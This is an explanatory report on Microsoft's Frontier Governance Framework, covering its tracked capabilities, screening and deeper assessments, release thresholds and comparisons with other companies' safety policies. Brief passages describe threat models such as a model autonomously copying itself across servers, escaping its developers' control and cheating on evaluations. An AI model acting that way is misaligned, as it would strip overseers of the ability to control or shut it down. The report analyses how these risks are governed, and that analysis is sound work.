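# Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and the AI capabilities it tracks

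## What is Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework?

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public policy for finding and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. It focuses on a short list of "tracked capabilities", which are abilities a model might acquire that Microsoft believes could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. The company commits to testing its most advanced models for these capabilities, rating the risk, and holding back any model with a high rating until safeguards lower it.

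The first edition of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) tracks three AI capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with offensive cyberoperations, and advanced autonomy, which is a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks by itself, including AI research. The second edition (February 2026) adds loss of control and harmful manipulation.

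Microsoft's Responsible AI program governs every AI model and system the company builds or deploys. The Frontier Governance Framework adds another layer for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the leading edge of what AI can do at the time. Most of Microsoft's AI falls outside the framework, including many models the company values for speed and efficiency. Because the leading edge moves, a frontier model of 2024 may be ordinary by 2026, so any company that wants to regulate itself at the frontier has to say where it thinks the frontier lies.

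Microsoft has drawn that line in two ways. In the 2025 version, it counted models that its own teams intended or expected to reach frontier performance, along with any model whose initial training used more than 10^26 FLOPs. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication, and the total is the usual measure of the computation used to train a model. Microsoft conceded that computation is an imperfect guide to ability. In the 2026 version, it replaced the figure with legal definitions, so the process now starts with any model that counts as a frontier model under laws such as the EU AI Act.

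### The promise made in Seoul

Microsoft wrote the framework to fulfil the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul, that sixteen companies had agreed to them. The British government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Microsoft and OpenAI as separate signatories, alongside companies such as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The commitments are voluntary and contain no penalty for a company that breaks them. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed them in the same release but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

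In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025. Each would assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, explain how it planned to stay below them, and say what it would do if it reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The signatories also agreed to assign staff and money to the work, report publicly on how they were carrying it out, and explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments and academics play in assessing the risks.

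The text refers to both developing and deploying models throughout. A model's developer is the company that trains it, and its deployer is the company that puts it into a product or service. Microsoft trains its own models, and it also sells OpenAI's models to customers and runs them inside its own products. When one signatory trains a model and another offers it to the public, each could regard the other as responsible for testing it and, if necessary, holding it back.

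In Seoul, the companies made commitments about "their" frontier models, wording that could apply to either company when OpenAI trains a model and Microsoft sells it. Microsoft had already described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with OpenAI, that reviewed frontier models before release. That description appeared in an October 2023 statement for an earlier summit in Britain, recorded in AGORA as *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023). According to Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*, the two companies had together defined the capability thresholds that triggered a review.

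The signatories can also choose which risks to cover. The commitments refer only to "severe risks" and don't require a company to include any particular one, such as nuclear weapons or mass manipulation. A company may define its thresholds by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or another relevant factor. It should take advice from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", explain how it arrived at its thresholds, and give examples of intolerable situations. It should also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

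The policies that followed therefore differ in the risks they cover. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Emirati company G42 covers only biological threats and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind covers both, as well as harmful manipulation and misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Cohere, a Canadian developer, addresses malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which most of the other companies handle under their everyday rules. Microsoft likewise made its own choice in 2025, to track three capabilities.

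### From first screening to release

When Microsoft trains a large new general-purpose model, it first screens the model in what it calls the leading indicator assessment. Staff run the model through benchmarks, which are standard tests, of broad skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. Microsoft treats these skills as precursors to dangerous abilities, though they are not dangerous in themselves, reasoning that a model with no unusual general ability is unlikely to be unusually good at helping build a weapon. Staff repeat the screening at several points during and after training so that they can notice a surprising jump in ability before the model is finished.

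If the model shows frontier-level ability, it undergoes a deeper capability assessment. Testers look directly for the tracked capabilities and try to elicit them in full, for instance by giving the model extra training or connecting it to tools. A test that underestimated the model would be of little use, since a determined attacker would not stop at the first attempt.

This stage depends largely on uplift, the extra ability a model gives a person beyond what existing tools and information already provide. A model that recites a public textbook provides no uplift, even if the contents are alarming, but one that helps a chemistry graduate get past the step where most attempts fail may provide a great deal. In both editions, Microsoft compares the model with what is available now, including open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. The uplift from a given Microsoft model therefore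 shrinks as other companies release stronger models, even though the model itself has not changed.

The outcome is a rating of low, medium, high or critical for each tracked capability. A capability threshold is the written description of what a model must be able to do to reach a given level. For CBRN weapons, a model rates as medium if it gives some assistance to a scientist with a doctorate who is working on a known threat. It rates as high if it gives someone with an ordinary scientific education meaningful uplift in developing and delivering that threat. The thresholds don't include test scores. Microsoft says this keeps the framework flexible while the science of evaluation is young, but it also leaves the company's own assessors to decide what counts as "meaningful". The 2026 version has no thresholds yet for loss of control or harmful manipulation.

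Microsoft can release a model with low or medium ratings under the ordinary rules of its Responsible AI program. A model with a high or critical rating first needs further review and stronger safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run the model elsewhere. Others limit what users can get from the model. Microsoft may monitor for abuse, train the model to refuse certain requests, or release it first to a small group of trusted users. The assessors then rate the model again, and the new rating must be low or medium.

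### Who signs off

In the last step, the Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to approve the model's release. Staff send them the ratings from before and after the safeguards, with a recommendation to release. The recommendation must argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation are good enough for a secure release. The officers must also be satisfied that staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can really do. This requirement is sensible because a team that wants to ship a product has reasons not to test it too thoroughly.

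Microsoft applies the same checks to this decision as to other corporate matters. The framework is subject to independent internal audit and board oversight, and employees can report concerns anonymously, with protection from retaliation. Microsoft also commits to publishing a model's risk classification and the relevant evaluations, except for details that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive. Outside experts may take part in the testing, but neither edition gives anyone outside Microsoft, including evaluators and governments, a vote on the release.

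Microsoft also promises that if it finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will stop development and deployment until mitigation methods have caught up. The wording is identical in both editions, and Microsoft repeated the promise in April 2025 in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary filing with the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. This goes further than promising to delay a launch, because it also covers development. METR counts Microsoft's policy among the eight of the twelve policies that set conditions for halting development.

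It is harder to judge how much the promise would bind Microsoft in practice. Mitigation presumably counts as sufficient when the risk is rated low or medium, but Microsoft's own staff assign that rating, using thresholds written in ordinary language. Neither edition specifies who would call a pause or what evidence would end one. These problems are common across the field. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the policies of twelve developers, found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or determine whether it had kept its word. Even a hypothetical company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored only 54%, three times the median.

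### The two editions

Microsoft met the French deadline with the 2025 version and replaced it a year later.

| Edition | Date | Tracked capabilities | Microsoft's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 version | February 2025 | 3 | The Seoul commitments of May 2024 |
| 2026 version | February 2026 | 5 | A one-year update after the EU completed its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and New York and California their frontier AI laws |

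No third edition appears to have been published as of early December 2026. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company's yearly account of how it governs AI, still links to the framework's February 2026 text. *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026) covered the report's publication in September.

As the reasons in the table show, Microsoft was keeping a voluntary promise in 2025, but by 2026 some of the same duties had become law. California's statute, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write a framework of this sort, publish it and comply with it. A company covered by the statute has less freedom to let its policy lapse, though it can still decide much of what the policy contains.

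The revisions tightened some parts of the policy and loosened others. Microsoft now commits to publishing any material change within 30 days of adopting it, whereas before it promised to publish changes upon adoption only "where appropriate". The minimum frequency for discussing possible improvements fell from every six months to every twelve. The 2025 version required models that had undergone the deeper capability assessment to repeat it at least every six months. The 2026 version requires a repeat only when something materially changes the risk from a deployed model, such as a new option for customers to fine-tune it, although the lighter screening still recurs every six months.

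Microsoft has since written that the 2026 changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy" and serve mainly to make its practice more transparent. That is hard to reconcile with the new rule on repeat assessments, unless the company already worked that way before it changed the text. As written, the rule allows a model that hasn't changed since release to go indefinitely without a second deep assessment, even if people outside Microsoft find new ways to use it.

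## Why did Microsoft pick CBRN weapons, offensive cyberoperations and advanced autonomy?

Microsoft has published general criteria for choosing which capabilities to track, but it hasn't argued separately for any of the three it chose. All three can be made to fit the criteria, but so can some capabilities it left out. The list also closely resembles those of other AI companies, especially OpenAI's from December 2023, so the criteria may only partly explain Microsoft's choices.

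### The tests Microsoft states

Under the 2025 version of the framework, Microsoft tracks capabilities that it believes "could emerge over the short-to-medium term" and that, without safeguards, could threaten national security or put public safety at risk on a large scale. It leaves longer-term or more speculative capabilities to research. The risk must also come mainly from what the model can do. Microsoft's Responsible AI program handles risks that depend more on how people use a model, or on laws and norms that vary between regions.

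These tests contain no figures, and Microsoft does not say how many years the medium term lasts or how many deaths would count as large-scale. Some competitors define harm more precisely. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI sets a lower threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A terrorist cyberattack on a power grid that caused $5 billion in damage and killed nobody would meet xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's. It is unclear from Microsoft's wording whether such an attack would count.

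A capability might also pass all three tests and still be left off the list. Microsoft says it studies a range of possible risks, assesses how severe and how likely each one is, and includes the "highest-priority" ones in the framework. This implies a ranking and a cut-off, but Microsoft has published neither.

Microsoft says internal and external experts advised it on the list but doesn't name them, so readers can't tell what backgrounds they had or whether any of them wanted a different list. By contrast, G42 named the outside collaborators who helped it refine its choice of risks, and xAI named bodies such as RAND and SecureBio that helped it work out how an attacker might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon.

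The missing reasoning matters most for advanced autonomy. Microsoft's definitions of the other two capabilities each include a harm, either a weapon or a destructive cyberattack. Completing expert-level tasks is harmless in itself, and many of Microsoft's customers are paying for it, so linking it to a national security threat takes a further argument. Amazon argues in its own policy that automated AI research could speed up the development of models that pose greater weapons and cyber risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body to which Microsoft belongs, raises the related concern that AI systems that improve themselves rapidly could outpace the institutions meant to govern them. Either argument would be a reason to track AI's ability to do AI research, but Microsoft's definition also covers other expert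 work, such as accounting, and the reason for including that is less obvious.

### Four candidates

The tests are easier to judge when applied to particular cases. Microsoft hasn't published its own results from doing this, so the ones here are inferred from its wording. The exception is bias, where the company has indicated its thinking.

AI help with biological weapons easily meets the test for inclusion. The danger already looked close in early 2025. METR notes that OpenAI had rated o1-preview and o1-mini medium risk because they could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. OpenAI also found that its research agent, deep research, was close to giving novices meaningful help before safeguards. An engineered epidemic could kill enormous numbers of people, and a pathogen is just as dangerous whatever a country's laws and customs.

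That argument doesn't apply to every kind of CBRN weapon. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which no model can supply, so the timing test is harder to pass. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lists nuclear and radiological risks among those that did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. Cohere rejected them outright because it considered the research into their likelihood too immature. Microsoft tracks all four kinds of weapon together and gives a model a single rating for them. It may have good reasons, since a single category is simpler and governments already group these weapons, but the stated tests don't require this grouping.

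Bias in hiring does not qualify, although it passes the timing test because employers can already use models to screen applicants. A biased model might turn away thousands of qualified people, which is a serious harm, but it would be a stretch to call that a threat to national security or public safety. The risk also depends on how the employer uses the model and on what local law counts as discrimination. Microsoft names bias and discrimination as examples of risks that are sensitive to context, and it expects whoever builds the model into a product to do further testing. NVIDIA, by contrast, includes unlawful discrimination at scale among its potential frontier risks, alongside cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

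Mass persuasion is harder to classify. Models can already write persuasive text, so timing is no reason to exclude it. METR describes the threat as large-scale manipulation, for instance to interfere in an election, which many governments would regard as a matter of national security. But the harm depends on the model's skill and also on who sees the messages, how they spread, and what the country regards as legitimate campaigning. The case for tracking persuasion, rather than leaving it to the Responsible AI program, therefore depends on how much weight is given to the model's skill relative to the social setting. Microsoft left persuasion out in 2025 and added harmful manipulation in 2026, without changing its test for which capabilities to track.

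Autonomous replication raises a different problem, because it was unclear in early 2025 whether a model would soon be capable of it. METR describes it as a model's ability to copy itself across servers, manage its own deployment and earn the money to keep running. The risk would plainly come from the model's abilities, and it could be very large, depending on what the copies did and whether anyone could shut them down. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, included autonomous replication in its policy. In 2023 OpenAI planned to track it, but by April 2025 the company had classed it as a subject for research.

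Microsoft doesn't mention self-copying in the 2025 version. The company may have regarded advanced autonomy as covering it, since a model that can complete expert-level tasks by itself would have many of the skills needed to copy itself. But the autonomy thresholds concern the length and difficulty of tasks and the automation of AI research. Microsoft may equally have considered self-copying too speculative, or not considered it separately.

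The tests therefore settle the cases that few people would dispute. For the others, the answer depends on how long assessors take the medium term to be and how much of a harm they attribute to the model, so two careful assessors could apply the same wording and produce different lists of capabilities.

### OpenAI had a similar list in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. It graded each from low, meaning the risk was not yet a significant problem, to critical, the highest level of concern. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2023) reported that month that OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below.

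Fourteen months later, Microsoft adopted the same four grades as OpenAI and the same cut-off for release. It also used the word "tracked", and its list has counterparts to all of OpenAI's four categories except persuasion. The two companies then revised their positions in opposite directions.

| Subject | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Microsoft, February 2026 |
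|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | CBRN | CBRN | Biological and chemical | CBRN |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Autonomy | Model autonomy | Advanced autonomy | AI self-improvement | Advanced autonomy |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Not tracked | Handled outside the framework | Tracked as harmful manipulation |

OpenAI's and Microsoft's autonomy categories differ more than their names suggest. According to Dawn, OpenAI was particularly concerned with whether a model could escape its programmers' control. OpenAI had earlier said, in a statement for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, that it meant to track the risk of "autonomous replication and adaptation". The 2025 version of Microsoft's framework defines autonomy in terms of skilled work, including AI research, and doesn't mention escape. Microsoft didn't add loss of control, which is closer to OpenAI's original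 concern, until 2026.

Microsoft may have copied OpenAI's list and removed persuasion. The companies were close partners, and Microsoft's staff had more than a year to study OpenAI's earlier document. So many shared features are unlikely to be a coincidence.

But the resemblance and the documents alone aren't enough to show whether one company borrowed from the other. The 2025 version of Microsoft's framework doesn't cite OpenAI's. The security industry has long graded software flaws from low to critical, so both companies could have taken the scale from there. They also belonged to the same industry body, had worked together on reviewing models before release, and may have consulted some of the same experts. Microsoft may even have influenced OpenAI on persuasion, since OpenAI removed it two months after Microsoft published a list without it. Whether the partnership affected which risks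 Microsoft accepted responsibility for is a separate question.

### How common the three domains are

The risks on Microsoft's list are common in other companies' policies, not just OpenAI's. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' policies, eleven cover chemical or biological weapons in some form, ten cover cyberattacks, and six, including Microsoft's, cover automated AI research or self-improvement. METR counts these as the most common threats across the policies. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA cover persuasion or manipulation. The comparison predates the 2026 version of Microsoft's framework.

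Four companies cover only these three areas: Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI. Anthropic's list matches Microsoft's most closely, with CBRN weapons, cyber operations and autonomous AI research. If Microsoft copied a competitor, these similarities don't establish which one. The comparison also uses later editions of some policies, so it can't show which company chose these areas first.

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum similarly found an emerging consensus on CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and "advanced autonomous behavior threats". Six of its members had policies at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and every policy covered at least two of the three.

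The Forum also identified four features to explain why these risks deserve special treatment. The model must add to the danger beyond what existing tools make possible, the harm must be severe and large-scale, there must be a credible path to it, and the harm must be sudden or potentially irreversible. The Forum treats a risk as credible even if it is unlikely, because a bad enough outcome can justify preparing for it. It also observes that countries generally agree about these dangers, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. Microsoft gives a similar reason for leaving culturally contextual risks to its Responsible AI program.

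Microsoft's stated tests don't cover how quickly a harm occurs or whether it can be reversed, and a test that did would help with the hard cases. A campaign to manipulate voters may take months, during which journalists and officials can respond, whereas an engineered pathogen may spread before anyone notices it. A company could exclude persuasion on that basis without deciding whether the model or its setting was to blame. OpenAI uses a similar criterion, that harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", but SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that OpenAI doesn't explain how the categories it excludes fail its criteria.

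The consensus is weaker evidence than it seems, because Microsoft's own choice is part of it. The Forum surveyed its members' policies, including the 2025 version of Microsoft's framework. In the 2026 version, Microsoft then cites the Forum's report among the work it contributes to and draws on. The companies may have independently identified the gravest dangers, or they may have read each other's policies and consulted the same small group of specialists. Either way, a shared list helps companies develop tests together and lets outsiders compare the results, but a danger they have all overlooked would be missing from every policy.

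### How outsiders rated the choice

SaferAI's researchers scored the twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. One researcher first assessed three of the four dimensions, and another assessed governance, the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. For Microsoft, they scored the 2025 version of its framework.

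| Dimension | Microsoft | Median of the twelve | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 13% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 28% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 25% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Microsoft's overall score was the median, but its score for risk identification, which covers how a company chooses which risks to focus on, tied for lowest with Naver's and Cohere's. The researchers listed "No indication of risk modelling, nor justification for focusing on certain risk domains" among Microsoft's weaknesses. Risk modelling means working out, step by step, how a capability could lead to harm, and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be.

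The 7% combines three scores. Coverage of known risks carries 40% of the weight. Microsoft received 25% for the range of risks it covers and 0% for explaining what it leaves out, an average of 12.5%. It received nothing for its search for previously unknown risks, which carries 20%, and 5% for risk modelling, which carries the remaining 40%. The calculation is therefore:

0.4 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 7

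Microsoft did much better on one component, scoring 50% for giving priority to severe and probable risks, because it says it assesses severity and likelihood before deciding what to track. Only Cohere scored higher on that criterion. But the criterion counts for little in the total score, and the researchers wanted Microsoft to publish the assessments.

The zero for explaining exclusions is arguably harsh. Microsoft does give general reasons for leaving risks out, since it sends speculative capabilities to research and context-dependent risks to another program. But it doesn't apply those reasons to manipulation or loss of control, the two omissions that the researchers highlight. They set a demanding standard, requiring companies to support exclusions with scientific literature, their own threat modelling or named outside experts. Meta, which also states criteria without applying them to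 what it excludes, received 10%. The same mark would have raised Microsoft's score for risk identification from 7% to only 9%, so the criticism of its risk identification would still stand.

The researchers also criticise Microsoft's risk modelling, saying they found no evidence of any risk models, but elsewhere in the study they describe its capability thresholds as "grounded in risk modelling". Perhaps they meant that the thresholds resemble what such modelling would produce, because the thresholds distinguish between experts and novices and between known and new threats.

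The study also measures what companies have published, which may differ from what they do. Microsoft could have had careful but unpublished risk models and still scored 5%. The researchers acknowledge this but defend the approach by arguing that companies ought to document these practices publicly. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's policy, which came third. Neither issue undermines the finding about Microsoft's list, which readers can check against the framework itself. The 2025 version defines each capability but doesn't explain how Microsoft chose it.

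### Risk modelling in the 2026 version

Microsoft filled part of this gap in the 2026 version, where it says it models the risks of each tracked capability with advice from external experts. It uses this modelling to identify which scenarios and threat actors to prioritise, how an AI model might raise or lower the risk, and how likely and severe the consequences would be. It also identifies technical bottlenecks, the steps at which an attempt to cause harm tends to get stuck.

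Microsoft uses the bottlenecks to rule out some scenarios early. Suppose that attackers can usually get into a power company's office network but fail to reach the systems that control the grid. If a model shows none of the skills needed to reach those systems, testers can set the scenario aside after the leading indicator assessment and focus the deeper capability assessment on scenarios in which the model might help attackers get past a bottleneck.

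The company also describes how it looks for new risks, including through literature reviews, incident monitoring, conversations with outside experts and open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangers nobody specified in advance. SaferAI gave the 2025 version no credit for open-ended red teaming, so the new version also addresses that criticism, at least on paper.

The new text does less to justify the list. Microsoft models the risks of capabilities it already tracks, and says it does so to guide red teaming and evaluation. A good model of biological attacks would help Microsoft decide what to test, but Microsoft could not use it to justify listing biological weapons and leaving out another danger unless it had modelled both and compared them. SaferAI calls for this in its criteria, which say companies should publish the risk models they decided not to prioritise along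 with those they did.

Microsoft hasn't published its risk models in either edition. It hasn't named the experts who informed them, described the scenarios, or given its estimates of likelihood and severity. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of the obstacles in weapons projects might help someone overcome them. But other companies safely publish some of this information. Meta outlines the scenarios it fears, including the fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and xAI divides the path to a biological or chemical weapon into steps at which it could intervene. Even Cohere, which came last in SaferAI's ranking, rates the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high in its published framework. Microsoft could safely publish similar ratings for the capabilities it tracks and for those it considered and rejected.

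## How does Microsoft decide whether a model has one of these capabilities?

Microsoft first chooses which models to screen and then which of those need a deeper assessment. Both steps rely partly on numbers, such as training computation and test scores, while the final rating is a judgement. If Microsoft excludes a model at either step, it doesn't run the tests for weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy on that model, so a mistake in these steps could matter more than one in the final rating.

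### Which models Microsoft screens

In the 2025 version, Microsoft screened models that it intended or expected to have "frontier capabilities", a term it defined using six general abilities:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding and awareness
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

A model had frontier capabilities if it made a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of these abilities, or went beyond it in most of them (at least four).

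Under that definition, a model that only equals the best existing model in all six abilities doesn't have frontier capabilities. This makes sense as a measure of what the new model adds, because anyone who wants those abilities can already get them elsewhere. But if the existing model has strong safeguards, an attacker it refuses could turn to a new model with weak safeguards or weights that anyone can download.

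Microsoft's separate trigger of 10^26 FLOPs applied even to models that were not expected to be highly capable. It counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. It excluded post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Microsoft said it would revisit the figure as companies learned to train more efficiently and to improve models in ways other than pre-training, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

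Microsoft names the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as examples of the laws that replaced both rules in the 2026 version.

The EU law has the lowest threshold. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and Article 51 presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOPs. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or impact are comparable. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). New York's law also uses 10^26.

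The switch to legal definitions widened the scope of Microsoft's screening in one way and narrowed it in another. Suppose Microsoft trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOPs and expects it to be unremarkable. The 2025 version let the company skip screening, but the 2026 version requires it if the EU law applies. Now suppose a team finds a much more efficient training method and uses 5 × 10^24 FLOPs to build a model that it expects to lead the field. The 2025 version clearly required screening, but the 2026 version doesn't unless the Commission designates the model or another law covers it.

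The second case is more worrying because the team already believes the model is exceptional. Microsoft might well screen it anyway, but the written policy no longer requires it to. The company screens some models that it has heavily fine-tuned, including other companies' models, but that rule also depends on computation.

### The first screening

Microsoft calls the six abilities precursors to the tracked capabilities, but it doesn't explain which ability could lead to which capability. Some links are easy to guess. Scientific reasoning could help someone develop a weapon, software engineering could help with a cyberattack, and planning could help with any long task. The link for spatial understanding is less obvious, though it might help someone assemble laboratory equipment.

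Under the 2025 version of the framework, Microsoft ran this screening during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment. The 2026 version added another round after post-training. This is an improvement because a model may learn much of its skill with tools in post-training, and a warning at that point gives staff more time to respond than one just before release.

Microsoft sets the same three conditions in both editions for the benchmarks it uses. A benchmark must measure an advanced general ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application, such as predicting financial markets. It must contain enough questions to account for variation in a model's answers to the same question. It must also have "low saturation", by which Microsoft means that the best models typically score below 70%.

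The 70% rule leaves room for a new model to score well above existing ones. If the best existing model scores 60% on a test and a new one scores 90%, staff can see that something has changed. If the best existing model already scores 97%, the new one can gain at most three points, whether it is slightly or vastly better. A saturated benchmark can still identify weak models, but Microsoft wants the screening to pick out unusually strong ones.

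Models have been improving so quickly that a test may not meet this condition for long. METR, an evaluation non-profit, measures AI agents on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and grades each task by how long it takes a skilled person. At the end of January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the performance of 14 models on a new, larger collection. On 8 May, just over three months later, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The collection no longer had enough hard tasks to tell the strongest models apart. The 70% rule is meant to avoid this problem, although METR doesn't express its limit as a percentage score and Microsoft hasn't said that it uses these tasks.

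Replacing a saturated test is expensive, partly because Microsoft wants a test that is hard enough to keep scores below 70% and has enough questions that luck doesn't decide the result. Hard tasks take a long time to write and to try out on people, so difficult tests tend to have few questions. In March 2026, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks to cover work that takes people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took longer than 30 hours. A company could meet both conditions by spending more on tests, but it would have to keep doing so.

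Replacing benchmarks frequently also makes results harder to compare over time. If Microsoft screens one model in February and another in November with different benchmarks, the scores don't show how much better the second model is. Staff would have to run both models on the same test.

The 2026 version also states no test for moving a model from the first stage to the second. Microsoft still sends any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" to the deeper assessment, but it has deleted the definition of that phrase. The old definition was loose, since Microsoft never said how large a "significant jump" had to be, but an outsider with a model's benchmark scores could argue that it led the field in four of the six abilities and therefore qualified. Microsoft may still use the old definition internally.

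### The deeper assessment

In the second stage, testers check whether the model has any of the tracked capabilities at a high or critical level. Microsoft says they use systematic measurements and adversarial testing, in which they try to make the model do what it should refuse to do. They record the method, the results and any doubts about whether the test is valid. The 2026 version also requires them to record their assumptions about the model. They might assume, for example, that users can't fine-tune the model, and the test result would mean little if Microsoft later let them.

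Bringing out the model's full ability is called elicitation. Besides using extra training and tools, testers may search for better prompts or have several copies of the model work together. METR, for example, first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks. It chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set and has people check suspicious successes for cheating. This usually takes at least one to two weeks, even though METR doesn't have to train the model to be dangerous.

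Microsoft can't match the resources of every possible attacker, so it asks testers to extrapolate. If they spend a week eliciting a model's hacking skills, for example, they should estimate what the relevant attackers could achieve with their own time, money and expertise. This is sensible but hard to do, because a government's hackers might discover a technique that the testers haven't thought of.

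The 2025 version of Microsoft's framework said that evaluations would involve qualified external experts "as appropriate". The 2026 version says Microsoft engages qualified third parties in ways that suit the model's risk profile. Sometimes they get access to the model and run their own tests, and sometimes they only review tests that Microsoft has already done. Internal experts who are independent of the team developing the model decide whether to involve them, so the decision stays inside the company but isn't made by the people with the most reason to avoid bad news. Third parties who only review Microsoft's tests can find a flawed method, but they would need access to the model to discover that a different prompt would have produced a much worse result.

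Finally, assessors may consider the model's uplift over existing tools and the social and institutional factors that affect whether an ability leads to harm. For instance, instructions for making a virus are less useful to a criminal if laboratories check every customer who orders dangerous DNA. The 2025 version treated these considerations as a regular part of the rating. The 2026 version says they "may also inform" it, which appears to make them optional.

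Assessors may also allow for "potential system-level mitigations", meaning safeguards in the product around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. But they use the results to assign what Microsoft calls the pre-mitigation score, which Microsoft uses to decide how strongly to protect the model's weights. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. If assessors lowered the score from high to medium because they expected a filter, Microsoft would protect the weights less because of a safeguard that doesn't work against theft. The framework doesn't require assessors to lower the score for this reason, but it doesn't clearly prohibit it.

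Microsoft now repeats the deeper assessment only after material changes. In its change log, it justifies this by citing "emerging industry standards" but doesn't name any. The six-monthly screening could still reveal that new tools or fine-tuning have improved an old model. But if Microsoft still judges frontier capabilities against the best models available, an old model could become more dangerous and still look less capable by comparison at each screening.

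### The thresholds

Microsoft's thresholds for the three original capabilities are the same in both editions. In paraphrase, they are:

| Rating | CBRN weapons | Offensive cyberoperations | Advanced autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Doesn't answer questions about developing and delivering these weapons, or gives only public information | Helps gather public information about cyber threats, but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
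| Medium | Gives some help to an expert with a doctoral-level education who is developing a known threat | Helps a low-skilled attacker with simple deception, such as phishing, by automating parts of the planning but not the execution | Completes more complex tasks, including software tasks worth a few hours of human work, but needs a person to fix complex errors or deal with changed conditions |
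| High | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert developing and delivering a novel threat, or to someone with ordinary scientific training developing and delivering a known one | Gives meaningful uplift to an attacker of low to medium skill in carrying out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of software flaws | Completes a range of general tasks worth several days of human work and corrects complex errors itself, or completes the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
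| Critical | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known one | Gives meaningful uplift to a low-skilled attacker in finding and exploiting major flaws, or enables a well-resourced expert to attack hardened targets in new and effective ways | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, greatly accelerating it |

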